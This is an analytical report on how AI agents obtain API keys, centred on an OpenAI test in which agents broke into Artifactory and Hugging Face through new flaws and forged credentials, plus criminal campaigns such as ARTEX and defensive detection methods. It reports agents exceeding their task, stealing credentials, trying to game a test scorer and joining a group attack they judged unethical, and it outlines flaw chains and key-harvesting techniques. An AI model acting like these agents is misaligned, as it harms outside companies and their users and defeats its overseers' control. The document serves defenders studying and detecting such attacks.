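The table groups the credentials by how the agents obtained them. "Through a new flaw" covers secrets that an exploit returned directly and secrets that the agents could read only because an exploit gave them access.

| Route | Credentials | Whose they were |
|---|---|---|
| Already exposed | Hugging Face tokens: one on May 13, six on May 26 and 14 on July 10 | Hugging Face users |
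| Already exposed | Login for the storage account at Organization 1 | A user of that service |
| Through a new flaw | Production and cloud credentials from a worker's environment variables | Hugging Face |
| Through a new flaw | Private network key, database passwords, messaging tokens, code repository key and cluster credentials | Hugging Face |
| Through a new flaw | Dozens of API keys for other companies' services | Not stated, probably Hugging Face |
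| Through a new flaw | Artifactory administrator token (June 26) and signing key (July 13) | OpenAI |
| Forged from stolen signing material | Tokens for Hugging Face's internal storage and for a user's private file | Nobody, because the agents made them |
| Forged from stolen signing material | Artifactory administrator tokens (July 13 and 19) | Nobody, because the agents made them |

Not all of the credentials were clearly stolen. OpenAI gave the agents their shared Artifactory login. The flawed server created the administrator token of June 26 for the agents, so they didn't take it from an administrator. On July 9, an agent posted an API key for CyberGym to the message board, but OpenAI does not explain where the key came from.

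The agents used new flaws to get onto Hugging Face's workers, but they obtained most of its secrets because internal controls were also poor. The weaknesses Hugging Face lists include overly broad access, long-lived credentials and an exposed cloud service that hands out machine credentials. With stricter permissions, the same exploits would have exposed far fewer secrets.

### Whether users' keys were among them

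The dozens of API keys that the agents took on July 12 come closest to meeting all three conditions for a "yes". They were real API keys, and the agents reached them after breaking in through flaws they had discovered. OpenAI lists the keys alongside a set of Kubernetes secrets, which operators normally use to pass passwords and keys to their own programs, so the API keys were probably ones that Hugging Face used to pay for or connect to outside services. But OpenAI does not say who owned the keys, and the answer would change if some belonged to users.

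Hugging Face holds secrets for its users, as its May 2024 breach showed, but it found no loss of these secrets in 2026. The company reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

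The account by noze gives some further support for this. The agents read an internal database used for processing datasets, but Hugging Face concluded from its network records that they had not extracted it in bulk. No outside investigator has publicly confirmed Hugging Face's findings. On July 16, before it had finished checking, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which was sensible but isn't evidence that the agents had taken the tokens.

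Later disclosures extended the known timeline of the episode but did not reveal a mass theft of users' keys. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers from May 13. The researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in but saw no sign that they had found one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had already disclosed the use of one exposed token on May 13.

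On July 19, agents in another test read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own secret manager, the largest haul by number. The secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. Secret managers are a good place to store keys, but they can't distinguish a legitimate program from an agent using that program's stolen credentials.

### How new the flaws were

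JFrog, which makes Artifactory, supports OpenAI's claim that the agents found zero-days. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so JFrog is best placed to confirm the claim. It worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and released fixes. The Hacker News reports that JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, described AI models as "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines".

OpenAI describes four Artifactory flaws as new:

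- a faulty signature check that gave agents administrator rights
- a request-forwarding flaw that gave them internet access
- a caching flaw that let them substitute their own program for a trusted one
- a flaw in how the server read package data, which let them run commands and steal its signing key

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. OpenAI also used its models to look for vulnerabilities after the incident, so the escaped agents may not have found all eight.

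An attacker could combine the Artifactory flaws into a critical attack if the server allowed anonymous access, according to JFrog's release notes, as reported by The Hacker News. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against it in production. An agent might have had a harder time attacking a server with the default settings.

The flaws were in Hugging Face's own system for processing datasets. Hugging Face fixed them only after the attack, which suggests that it hadn't known about them. That would make them zero-days, though they were of well-known types. Hugging Face judged that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. The agents' advantage was the number of things they could try. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which didn't advance the attack.

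The agents could also build on each other's work. The agent that found the file-disclosure flaw had found the 14 exposed tokens the day before. Once another agent had reproduced the exploit and posted the method, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Their attempts were therefore far from independent, because a single discovery changed the chances of success for every agent on the board.

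Two OpenAI models took part in the intrusion. A model built only for internal research developed the main chain of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, mostly used what the first model had found. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the template injection on another worker, but Hugging Face's controls stopped it from reading the cluster's secrets. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence of what the internal model could discover than of what GPT-5.6 Sol could discover by itself.

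### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents took credentials to help them cheat on a test. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, which the agents believed the site might host. OpenAI also describes an attempt to find the solutions instead of solving the tasks.

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' recorded reasoning when Hugging Face did not, reached a slightly different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any ExploitGym task, so they no longer needed the answers.

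The agents still expected to fail, because they had inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how to satisfy this scorer from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned that check on, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had.

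The agents had broad access to Hugging Face's systems for about two days, and they spent it looking for material about a test. The fact that they didn't take users' keys in bulk is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't have. It also isn't evidence that they could have, because users' secrets may have been encrypted or stored in systems that the agents never entered, and neither company has described an attempt to reach those secrets.

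### The conditions that produced the attack

OpenAI had removed several safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests or the standing instructions that customers' agents receive. Hugging Face notes that no human directed the individual steps of the intrusion.

The internal model was also unusually persistent. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to keep working for longer and to work with other agents. Some of that training had rewarded the wrong behavior. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it exploited a flaw in the exercise to copy the hidden original and was rewarded.

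Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

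### What OpenAI's hundredfold reduction measures

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when it ran the model with the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the program that runs the model and gives it tools) that its customers use. OpenAI attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to that of Codex, its programming agent, in another, so it isn't clear whether it tested both.

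The large reduction in the agent's inclination to attack matters to anyone worried that an ordinary customer's agent will start breaking into other companies. But Codex's system prompt, for example, tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and a model that follows those instructions still has whatever skill it would need to find the flaws.

A thief would not include those instructions. They could write a prompt that asks for the theft and run the model in their own harness. OpenAI's filters are a separate obstacle, since they try to block hacking requests whatever the prompt contains. The hundredfold figure doesn't measure how well the filters work, and the filters offer no protection if the thief runs a model outside its developer's control.

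A hundredfold fall in the rate also doesn't mean a hundredfold fall in the chance of a breach when many agents are running. As an invented example, suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 3% chance of attacking outside systems. It is then practically certain that at least one will. If the chance falls to 0.03% and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

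The expected number of attacking agents has fallen from 30 to 0.3, but the chance of at least one has fallen only from nearly 100% to 26%. An attack may fail, so the chance of a breach would be lower in both cases. But at Hugging Face, one agent found the dataset flaw and hundreds followed. If agents can share what they learn, the chance that any of them starts an attack may matter more than the expected number of attackers.

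## How automated attackers take keys without a new exploit

Criminals who use AI agents to steal API keys have mostly relied on default passwords, published flaws and keys left in the open. OpenAI's agents found several new flaws in July, but the 14 user tokens they took came from a public dataset. This kind of theft may not require new exploits, or such exploits may become common once the easy targets are gone.

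### The ARTEX campaign

ARTEX is the framework behind the thefts that Amazon investigated. An operator gives it a target and a goal. A planning agent divides the goal into smaller tasks, and worker agents run security tools and interpret the results. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it needs access to one that someone pays for. In the main campaign, the victims paid, because the agents used stolen keys to run the model while they searched for more keys.

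The agents' records list hundreds of targets, according to Cybernews. Some may not have lost any keys. The targets include gateways such as LiteLLM, One API and Veloera, and tools for building AI applications, such as Dify and FastGPT. The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, favor companies' production sites over personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Sample instructions excluded government domains and targets in mainland China.

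According to Columbus Post, the agents tried default passwords, unfinished installations, exposed files, published flaws, weak login checks, and request-forgery flaws that could expose a server's cloud credentials. They also searched public code repositories, software packages, container images and notebooks for keys. Amazon considered these weaknesses largely familiar, but the agents added speed and persistence.

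News reports give different end dates for the campaign. Cybernews says it ran from October 3 until Amazon disrupted it on November 5, while Columbus Post says it ended in mid-November. In Amazon's post, Moses says the company's decoy servers captured the agents' requests from October 3 to November 5, so the thefts could have started earlier and continued later.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI traced malicious use of the tool back to at least August, but that use includes many attackers, not only the key thieves. The alert summarizes 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm Amazon's account.

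The security company Check Point found agents running large-scale attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Another company, Censys, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so the number of separate operators is probably much lower. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

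### How many keys lie within easy reach

LiteLLM's administrator key has an example value that operators are supposed to replace. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways (9.6%) still accepted the example, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Anyone who knew it could access the provider keys behind those gateways without finding a flaw.

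In findings from September 2026, Google described a group of agents that planned, built and ran a harvesting operation in under six hours and took thousands of credentials. Google also found a separate server holding more than 23,800 secrets, though some may have been duplicates or already canceled, so the number of working keys may be lower. An attacker who can gather thousands of credentials within hours has little reason to spend that time looking for one new flaw.

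GitGuardian tested whether an agent could find keys that people had left exposed. The agent found eight of nine planted secrets and declined to use them. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from the impression that leaked secrets are easy to find. With only nine secrets, the result is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

The agent refused to use the secrets, but thieves can choose another agent. According to NDTV Profit, the FBI found that attackers running ARTEX most often chose Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular because they were capable and cheap, and showed no observable safeguards when the attacker described the job as penetration testing.

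Some key thieves may not need AI. In July 2026, researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, described NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that searches for exposed AI services and collects the cloud keys on them. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that the operator's control panel listed 3,811 unique Amazon cloud keys. That number is doubtful, because other figures on the panel contradict each other. XLab's own sensors, which are more reliable, showed that over half of the botnet's exploit traffic went to two ordinary targets, the control interfaces of Docker and Jenkins, which companies use to run and build software. Another 10% was guesses at weak passwords.

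An exposed key can also lead to a theft that at first seems to involve a software flaw. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM containing malware that stole credentials from anyone who installed it. LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had entered its systems through a recently patched vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Two days later, the company said that in May it had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It had removed the file but never revoked the key, which the attacker used in October.

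Because of that oversight, people downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz finding reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could access. The attacker is unidentified and may not have used AI agents, but the incident shows how one exposed key can lead to the theft of many others, including from companies that had set up their own gateways correctly.

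### What attackers do when the easy route fails

In the documented cases, when the target had closed the obvious routes, attackers' agents usually tried something other than finding a new exploit. This suggests that they could not readily find new exploits.

Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* attributes the break-ins to exposed management ports and weak passwords with no second login check, and Amazon saw no use of FortiGate vulnerabilities. In comments reported by The Hacker News, Amazon's CJ Moses said AI had let an individual or small group work at a scale that once needed a larger and more skilled team. But when targets resisted, the attacker had trouble writing new exploit code or working out why an attempt had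 failed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Amazon took this as evidence that the attacker was a novice.

Another attacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a program for running AI agents, and had it attack 460 targets largely without human help. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that an exploit for a published Langflow flaw failed because the target's configuration didn't match. The agent then searched for more valuable targets, chose a different product and obtained exploit code for that product's published flaws, rather than looking for a new flaw in Langflow.

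IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign's agent obtained authentication cookies from only three systems, fewer than 1% of its targets. These cookies keep a user logged in and, like API keys, generally work for anyone who has a copy. A person choosing each target by hand might give up at that success rate, but an agent can keep going at little extra cost.

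Attackers can also use published flaws to steal keys from a gateway. Microsoft (2026) observed attackers' code inside LiteLLM gateways reading the environment variables, picking out the provider keys, the master key and the database logins, and sending them to the attackers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports almost 3,000 attempts to steal the same kinds of keys from decoys through a LiteLLM flaw whose first fix was incomplete. The flaw remained usable through several later releases, so an operator who had installed that fix could still have lost keys.

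Amazon's decoys recorded a rise in attempts to use known flaws in common AI software, from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Attempts against other technologies grew by about 80%. The median time before a new decoy received its first AI-related exploit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

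More than 70% of the 2026 exploits against AI systems were new to Amazon's data. The flaws they used may already have been public, so they weren't necessarily zero-days. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that nearly half of the new exploits targeted flaws published that same year.

Clubic also describes an intruder that didn't need a flaw to get credentials. An Amazon decoy posed as a server that offers tools to AI agents, and one tool handed out fake cloud credentials. The intruder picked out that tool in 348 milliseconds and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then asked for a key to Amazon Bedrock. Amazon was moderately confident that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

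### Whether attackers will need new exploits

The cases above support the view that new exploits are rarely worth the effort while so many keys are exposed. The easy targets are not disappearing quickly. LiteLLM knew about its exposed file but left the key active for five months. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that ARTEX users stole personal data from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

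But the economics are less favorable to this view than they first appear, because an attacker can reuse a new exploit. In Wiz's survey, the example key opened 294 gateways. An exploit that worked on all 3,074 would open another 2,780. Suppose that finding it cost $10,000, an invented figure far above the roughly $25 per flaw in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The cost per additional gateway would be

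$10,000 ÷ 2,780 ≈ $3.60.

A single working provider key could easily be worth more than that. The exploit would work only on some versions of the software and might not reach the keys on all of those. But even if it opened only one in ten of the additional gateways, each one opened would cost $36.

The known thieves don't use new exploits, even though these could be a bargain. One reason may be that they already have all the keys they need, but it is probably not the only one, because a thief can sell any extra keys. Sellers list stolen provider keys in bulk on Telegram channels and gray-market sites (rud.is, 2026).

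A better explanation is that the thieves' agents aren't good enough at finding new exploits. In the tests described earlier, the best agents ran on the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic and still missed most of the flaws in live web applications. The thieves often use cheaper models. New exploits also lose value with use, because each attack may hit a decoy or leave a record that leads the software's maker to the flaw. One update can then close the flaw for everyone who installs it, whereas a default password keeps working until each operator changes it.

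These obstacles could shrink, and cheap discovery could then change how thieves get keys. If a cheap model becomes as good at finding flaws as today's best ones, thieves can replace each exploit when it stops working. Cisco Talos collected logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind and found many people using the tools for vulnerability research or bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. Some of that work may be legitimate, so the logs are better evidence of interest in finding flaws than of criminal success.

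Other evidence for this view comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Adam Marre, the chief information security officer of Arctic Wolf, told KSL that attackers found "orders of magnitude" more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in the previous two years, but he gave no figures. Anthropic claimed that its Mythos 5 model could find and exploit unknown bugs in every major operating system, according to FedScoop. That claim doesn't cover web services, and thieves may not have access to the model without its safeguards.

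Current evidence suggests that thieves seldom need new exploits, at least when they don't care whose keys they take. A thief who wants the keys in one particular service can't move on to an easier target. If that service has changed its default passwords, installed its updates and kept its credentials private, a new exploit may be one of the few ways left. The ARTEX campaign is therefore less reassuring for that service's operator than the average figures suggest.

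The known cases also overrepresent methods that defenders can recognize. Amazon's count of 6.2 million attempts covers only known flaws, so it would not rise if attackers switched to unknown ones. Investigators also learn most about careless attackers. CrowdStrike found the South Korean operation partly because the attackers had left their prompts and session histories in public folders, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Check Point Research says the more capable users of AI on criminal forums leave far fewer traces. How the AntiFox attackers, who used an offshoot of ARTEX, got in remains unknown. They may have used a new flaw, or an old one that left no record.

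This problem affects the ARTEX records less because they contain the agents' own notes. If the agents had regularly broken in through new flaws, they would probably have recorded it there, even if Amazon could not have recognized the attacks from outside. But the notes cover only operators whose agents happened to send requests to Amazon's decoys.

Defenders could test the two views with decoy gateways that run the latest software, use strong passwords and hold planted keys. If attackers repeatedly took those keys through flaws unknown to the software's maker, new exploits would be in regular use. Records of the attackers' agents finding the flaws would show that AI was responsible. If the decoys kept their keys while thefts from neglected gateways continued, that would favor the view that thieves are content with easy targets. The strongest support for that view would be a fall in thefts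 after operators closed most of the easy routes, with no rise in attacks through unknown flaws.

Attacks that come before a flaw is public are a weaker signal. Amazon found an attempt on one of its decoys on October 17, 2026, four days before the two PHP2Shell flaws were publicly disclosed. The people preparing the fix already knew about the flaws and were keeping them secret under an embargo, so the attacker could have learned of them from a leak or discovered them independently. Amazon does not attribute the attempt to AI.

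## Detecting theft at the service that holds the keys

The service that holds users' API keys has the first chance to detect a theft, before the thief tries any of the keys, but it can't count on recognizing how the thief got in. Many security tools compare incoming requests with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Signatures help against published flaws, but nobody has written one for a novel exploit. At best, a general signature may catch a new exploit that closely resembles an old one.

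The exploit only gets the thief inside, though. Reading the keys and getting them out looks much the same whichever flaw came first. Elastic, a company that sells security software, went through the Hugging Face intrusion stage by stage and recommends alarms for four effects of this sort:

- a program that handles data or web requests starts a command shell or a download tool
- a process collects credentials from environment variables or files
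- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination

Elastic matched its rules to the intrusion after reading the public accounts, and it replayed the attack through one of its products with mock data. The exercise shows that the rules fit the attack, but matching rules to a known attack is easier than detecting it as it happens.

The first theft at Hugging Face might have set off only one of these alarms, because the attacker took the worker's secrets without starting a shell. A defender watching only for a shell would have lost about 11 and a half hours, which is a good reason to monitor reads first.

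### Recording every read of a key

Each time a stored key is read, the service needs to record the reader, the key, and where the request came from. It can then count how many keys each reader has read.

A secret manager can keep its own record of who reads a secret. Microsoft's incident response team says that when Azure Key Vault, the company's secret manager, logs a read, the entry includes the caller's network address, the identity behind the request (a person, an application or a combination), the operation, and the name and version of the secret.

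If the keys are stored in a database, the operator often has to turn on logging of reads, and should also record how many rows each query returned. A thief who already has the server's encryption key can copy the whole table of encrypted keys in one query and decrypt it elsewhere, so a single line in the log may record the theft of every user's key.

Even a complete vault log can be ambiguous, because a gateway reads all its users' keys under its own identity. The log entry looks the same whether the gateway is serving a user or is under a thief's control. The gateway can make the log more useful by recording which user's request each read was for.

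If a service fetches its keys once at startup and keeps them in memory or environment variables, the vault logs only that fetch. A thief who later copies the keys from the running program never contacts the vault, so the theft leaves no entry in its log. Fetching each key only when a request needs it closes much of this gap, but makes the service slower and more dependent on the vault.

A company may not have the logs for its customers' API keys. In November 2026, Microsoft found that attackers had exploited a flaw in Azure API Management, a gateway service that issues and checks API keys for its customers' users. iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?* reports that Microsoft closed the access path the next day but warned that the attackers might already have taken credentials. These could include Key Vault secrets that the gateway referenced.

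Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether their data has leaked, had used the gateway for its subscribers' keys since 2019. It couldn't confirm whether the attackers had reached those keys, so it warned its subscribers and let them decide whether to rotate their keys. The article doesn't connect the attack with AI.

### Reads that break the pattern

Once the service records which keys it reads, it can compare those reads with the ones its work requires. Suppose a gateway stores keys for 1,000 users, of whom 60 are active in a typical hour. It should decrypt about 60 different keys in that hour. If it decrypts 900, something other than customer requests is causing the extra reads.

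A limit on the number of keys read per hour would catch a thief who reads many keys quickly, but a patient thief could stay below it. A better rule requires every read to match a request from the key's owner. The service can then detect even a single unmatched read, however slowly the thief works. The rule still misses a thief who copies keys when users' own requests load them into memory.

Backups, migrations and key rotations also read every key, so the operator has to exempt them from the alarm. Each exemption should cover only one identity, on one machine, at a scheduled time, because a thief would most want an identity that can read every key without raising an alarm.

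The number of requests made with a stolen key can make the theft very obvious. Columbus Post reports a case from the internet company Cloudflare in which attackers with a stolen token requested database dumps about 400 times within an hour. The token had no rate limit and worked from any address. Limiting either the request rate or the allowed addresses would have slowed the attackers or given an early warning. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether the requests returned any data.

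A change in who may read the keys should also trigger an alarm. In an intrusion that Microsoft described in May 2026, attackers took over an account with the Owner role on a Key Vault. They changed the vault's access settings and then read many secrets from it, including database logins, according to @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026). They used ordinary administrative functions, so each step could pass for maintenance. A permission change followed within minutes by a bulk read is much harder to explain as maintenance.

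Failed reads are often the earliest warning, since an intruder rarely knows at first what a stolen identity can reach. Before the Hugging Face agents found the flaw that exposed the worker's secrets, they tried to make the service fetch cloud credentials from another address, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that the intruder in a separate attack on an Azure customer asked for the keys to a storage account that didn't exist. A working program seldom asks for something that doesn't exist, so even one such request is worth investigating.

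The first use of a key after months of disuse is easy to flag, and such events are rare enough for a person to check each one. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions a case from the security company Barracuda in which an attack started with an unused cloud key and spread to about 10 cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

### Outgoing traffic from machines that should send none

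The next step is to monitor outbound traffic. Its destination is more useful than its size, which is almost no help to a defender because keys are so short. At 100 characters each, 1,000 keys come to about 100 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

A machine that converts datasets may have no reason to contact the internet, and an AI gateway mainly needs to reach its model providers. The operator can list the permitted destinations, block all others and treat every blocked attempt as an alarm. Blocking only known bad addresses is much weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face moved their communications between ordinary public services, so there was no fixed hostile address to block.

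Blocking outgoing connections doesn't always stop a theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* describes an attack on an internet provider in which direct outgoing connections failed. The attackers set up a relay inside the network and sent data out through webhook and notification services, which programs use to send each other automatic messages. Defenders also need to watch for unusual traffic between their own machines. The blocked connections still gave the provider a warning it could have acted on.

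A file-disclosure flaw like the one at Hugging Face defeats this approach because the service sends the secrets in its normal reply to a visitor. The service can instead search its replies for strings formatted like API keys. A reply should almost never contain a stored key, so a match strongly suggests a leak, but the search will miss keys returned in encoded form.

### How Hugging Face noticed its intruder

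All these alarms sometimes go off for innocent reasons, and a large service can have more alerts than its staff can review. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely intrusions from routine activity in its security records. This system flagged the July attack by connecting several signals.

An invented example shows why the connection matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and three kinds of alarm, and each alarm goes off by mistake on 1% of machines on any day. The staff get 10 false alarms of each kind, or 30 a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three happen on one machine on the same day is

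0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

If false alarms were independent, all three would go off on the same machine about once in 1,000 days across 1,000 machines, so a machine that sets off all three would be worth waking someone for. In practice, they aren't independent, because one software update can set off all three. A language model may handle this better than a fixed rule, since it can read the details and recognize an update. Hugging Face's disclosure shows that such triage can catch an intrusion, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how reliable the triage is.

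Hugging Face seems to have lost time between the alert and the response. The main attack began early on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off the agents on Monday. It later improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This change suggests that alerts didn't always reach someone that quickly before, so one probably waited over the weekend. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, and triage may also have been slow.

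Faster paging could have prevented much of the damage by bringing in a responder on Saturday, because the agents didn't reach several clusters until early on Sunday. But it would not have protected the first production credentials, which the agents shared within half an hour. To protect those, a service would need an automatic response, such as cutting off a worker as soon as it does something no worker should do. Cutting off a machine is easier to justify when another machine can take over its work.

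When Hugging Face used AI to analyze the attack, it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A service that plans to use a language model for triage should test it beforehand on real attack commands.

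### Signs of automation

Investigators usually first suspect an agent because of its speed. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose agents searched GitHub for application secrets and used them inside the victims' organizations. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) recounts one case in which an agent found an application's leaked secret, signed in as that application, and began taking data from a Key Vault five minutes after it started searching. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version.

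Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time Microsoft saw in this case, not an average. The articles disagree about which tool was used. Help Net Security attributes the intrusion to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

The five minutes include the search on GitHub, which the victim couldn't see, so the victim had less time than that to react. The agent had a valid credential and needed no exploit, so the vault's log would have shown a permitted application reading secrets. A defender could still have noticed an unfamiliar network address, a burst of errors, or an application reading secrets it had never needed before.

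A wide range of requests is another sign, because an agent can try many things at once or many versions of the same thing. Cybersecurity360 reports Microsoft's advice that bursts of varied, unusual requests from one source are a more reliable sign of ARTEX than any fixed piece of text. In the Azure attack described earlier, the intruder used two stolen application identities, and with one of them listed the virtual machines and resource groups of two subscriptions in five seconds.

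Fast correction of errors is perhaps the most telling sign of AI assistance, because the attacker has to understand what went wrong. During the attack on the internet provider, the intruder diagnosed a blocked connection and found a way around it within minutes. Microsoft thought this strongly suggested AI assistance because nobody could have scripted a response to that obstacle in advance, but it concluded that the evidence didn't establish complete autonomy. It linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, an AI hacking framework, partly because the intruder had contacted a domain that hosted the tool's control panel, which is better evidence than speed.

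Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. Hugging Face's responders saw agents repeat actions that had already worked, and follow skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands. These mistakes can help an investigator understand an intrusion, but they are poor grounds for blocking anyone, and Elastic suggests using them only as context for other alarms.

None of these signs proves that an AI was involved, because ordinary scripts can also work quickly and search widely. Microsoft (2026) describes malicious software packages that searched for secrets in Amazon's secret manager across more than 16 regions as soon as someone installed them. A fixed program can do this. The attackers who changed the Key Vault's settings in May had tricked employees into approving logins, an old human method. But they also used a custom Python script to search the victim's directory of users and applications,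 according to Microsoft (2026).

A script can also produce what looks like quick correction. If its author expects an interface to have several versions, the script can try each in turn, and the log will show a failure followed by a success. The 28-second gap in Microsoft's case is consistent with an agent reading an error message and trying again, but also with a person using good tools or a script with a built-in delay.

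It is just as risky to infer from a slow pace that a person is carrying out the attack, because an automated attack can also be slow. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that one stolen identity made just over 300 successful discovery requests in about 15.5 hours, or roughly one every three minutes. The other attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, about one every 14 seconds. Microsoft took the timing, the overlapping login tokens and the division of work as signs of automation. The attacker's attempts to delete databases failed because they used an unsupported interface version, much the same error that the Key Vault agent had corrected in 28 seconds.

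Amazon has made the most careful argument that an intruder was an AI agent, using evidence from the decoy tool server described earlier. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, the intruder took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy.

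Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake. A script could have kept up the pace but couldn't have used tools its author had never seen. This rules out a script and a person working without an agent, but a person could still have chosen the strategy during those pauses and left the typing to an agent, so Amazon's moderate confidence seems about right.

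The operator of a service that holds users' keys can usually wait to find out whether a thief was a person, a script or an agent. If someone has copied 1,000 users' keys, those users need new ones in any case.

### Decoy keys

A decoy key has no legitimate use, so the service doesn't have to work out whether its use is normal. Any attempt to use it means someone has taken it, except when the service's own staff occasionally use it by mistake.

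Suppose a service mixes 10 decoys with 1,000 real keys, and a thief takes 100 of the 1,010 at random. The chance that the first decoy isn't among them is 910/1,010, because the thief leaves 910 keys behind. If the first decoy is one of those, the chance for the second is 909/1,009, and so on. The chance that the thief takes none of the ten is

(910/1,010) × (909/1,009) × … × (901/1,001) ≈ 0.35.

The thief therefore takes at least one decoy about 65% of the time. The alarm may sound less often, because it depends on the thief trying the key. If the thief tries only 50 of the 100 keys, also at random, the calculation becomes

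1 − (960/1,010) × (959/1,009) × … × (951/1,001) ≈ 0.40.

A thief who takes and tries a single key sets off the alarm with a chance of 10/1,010, or about 1%. More decoys help, but far more against bulk theft:

| What the thief does | Chance of an alarm with 10 decoys | Chance of an alarm with 30 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 100 keys and tries all of them | 65% | 96% |
| Takes 100 keys and tries 50 | 40% | 78% |
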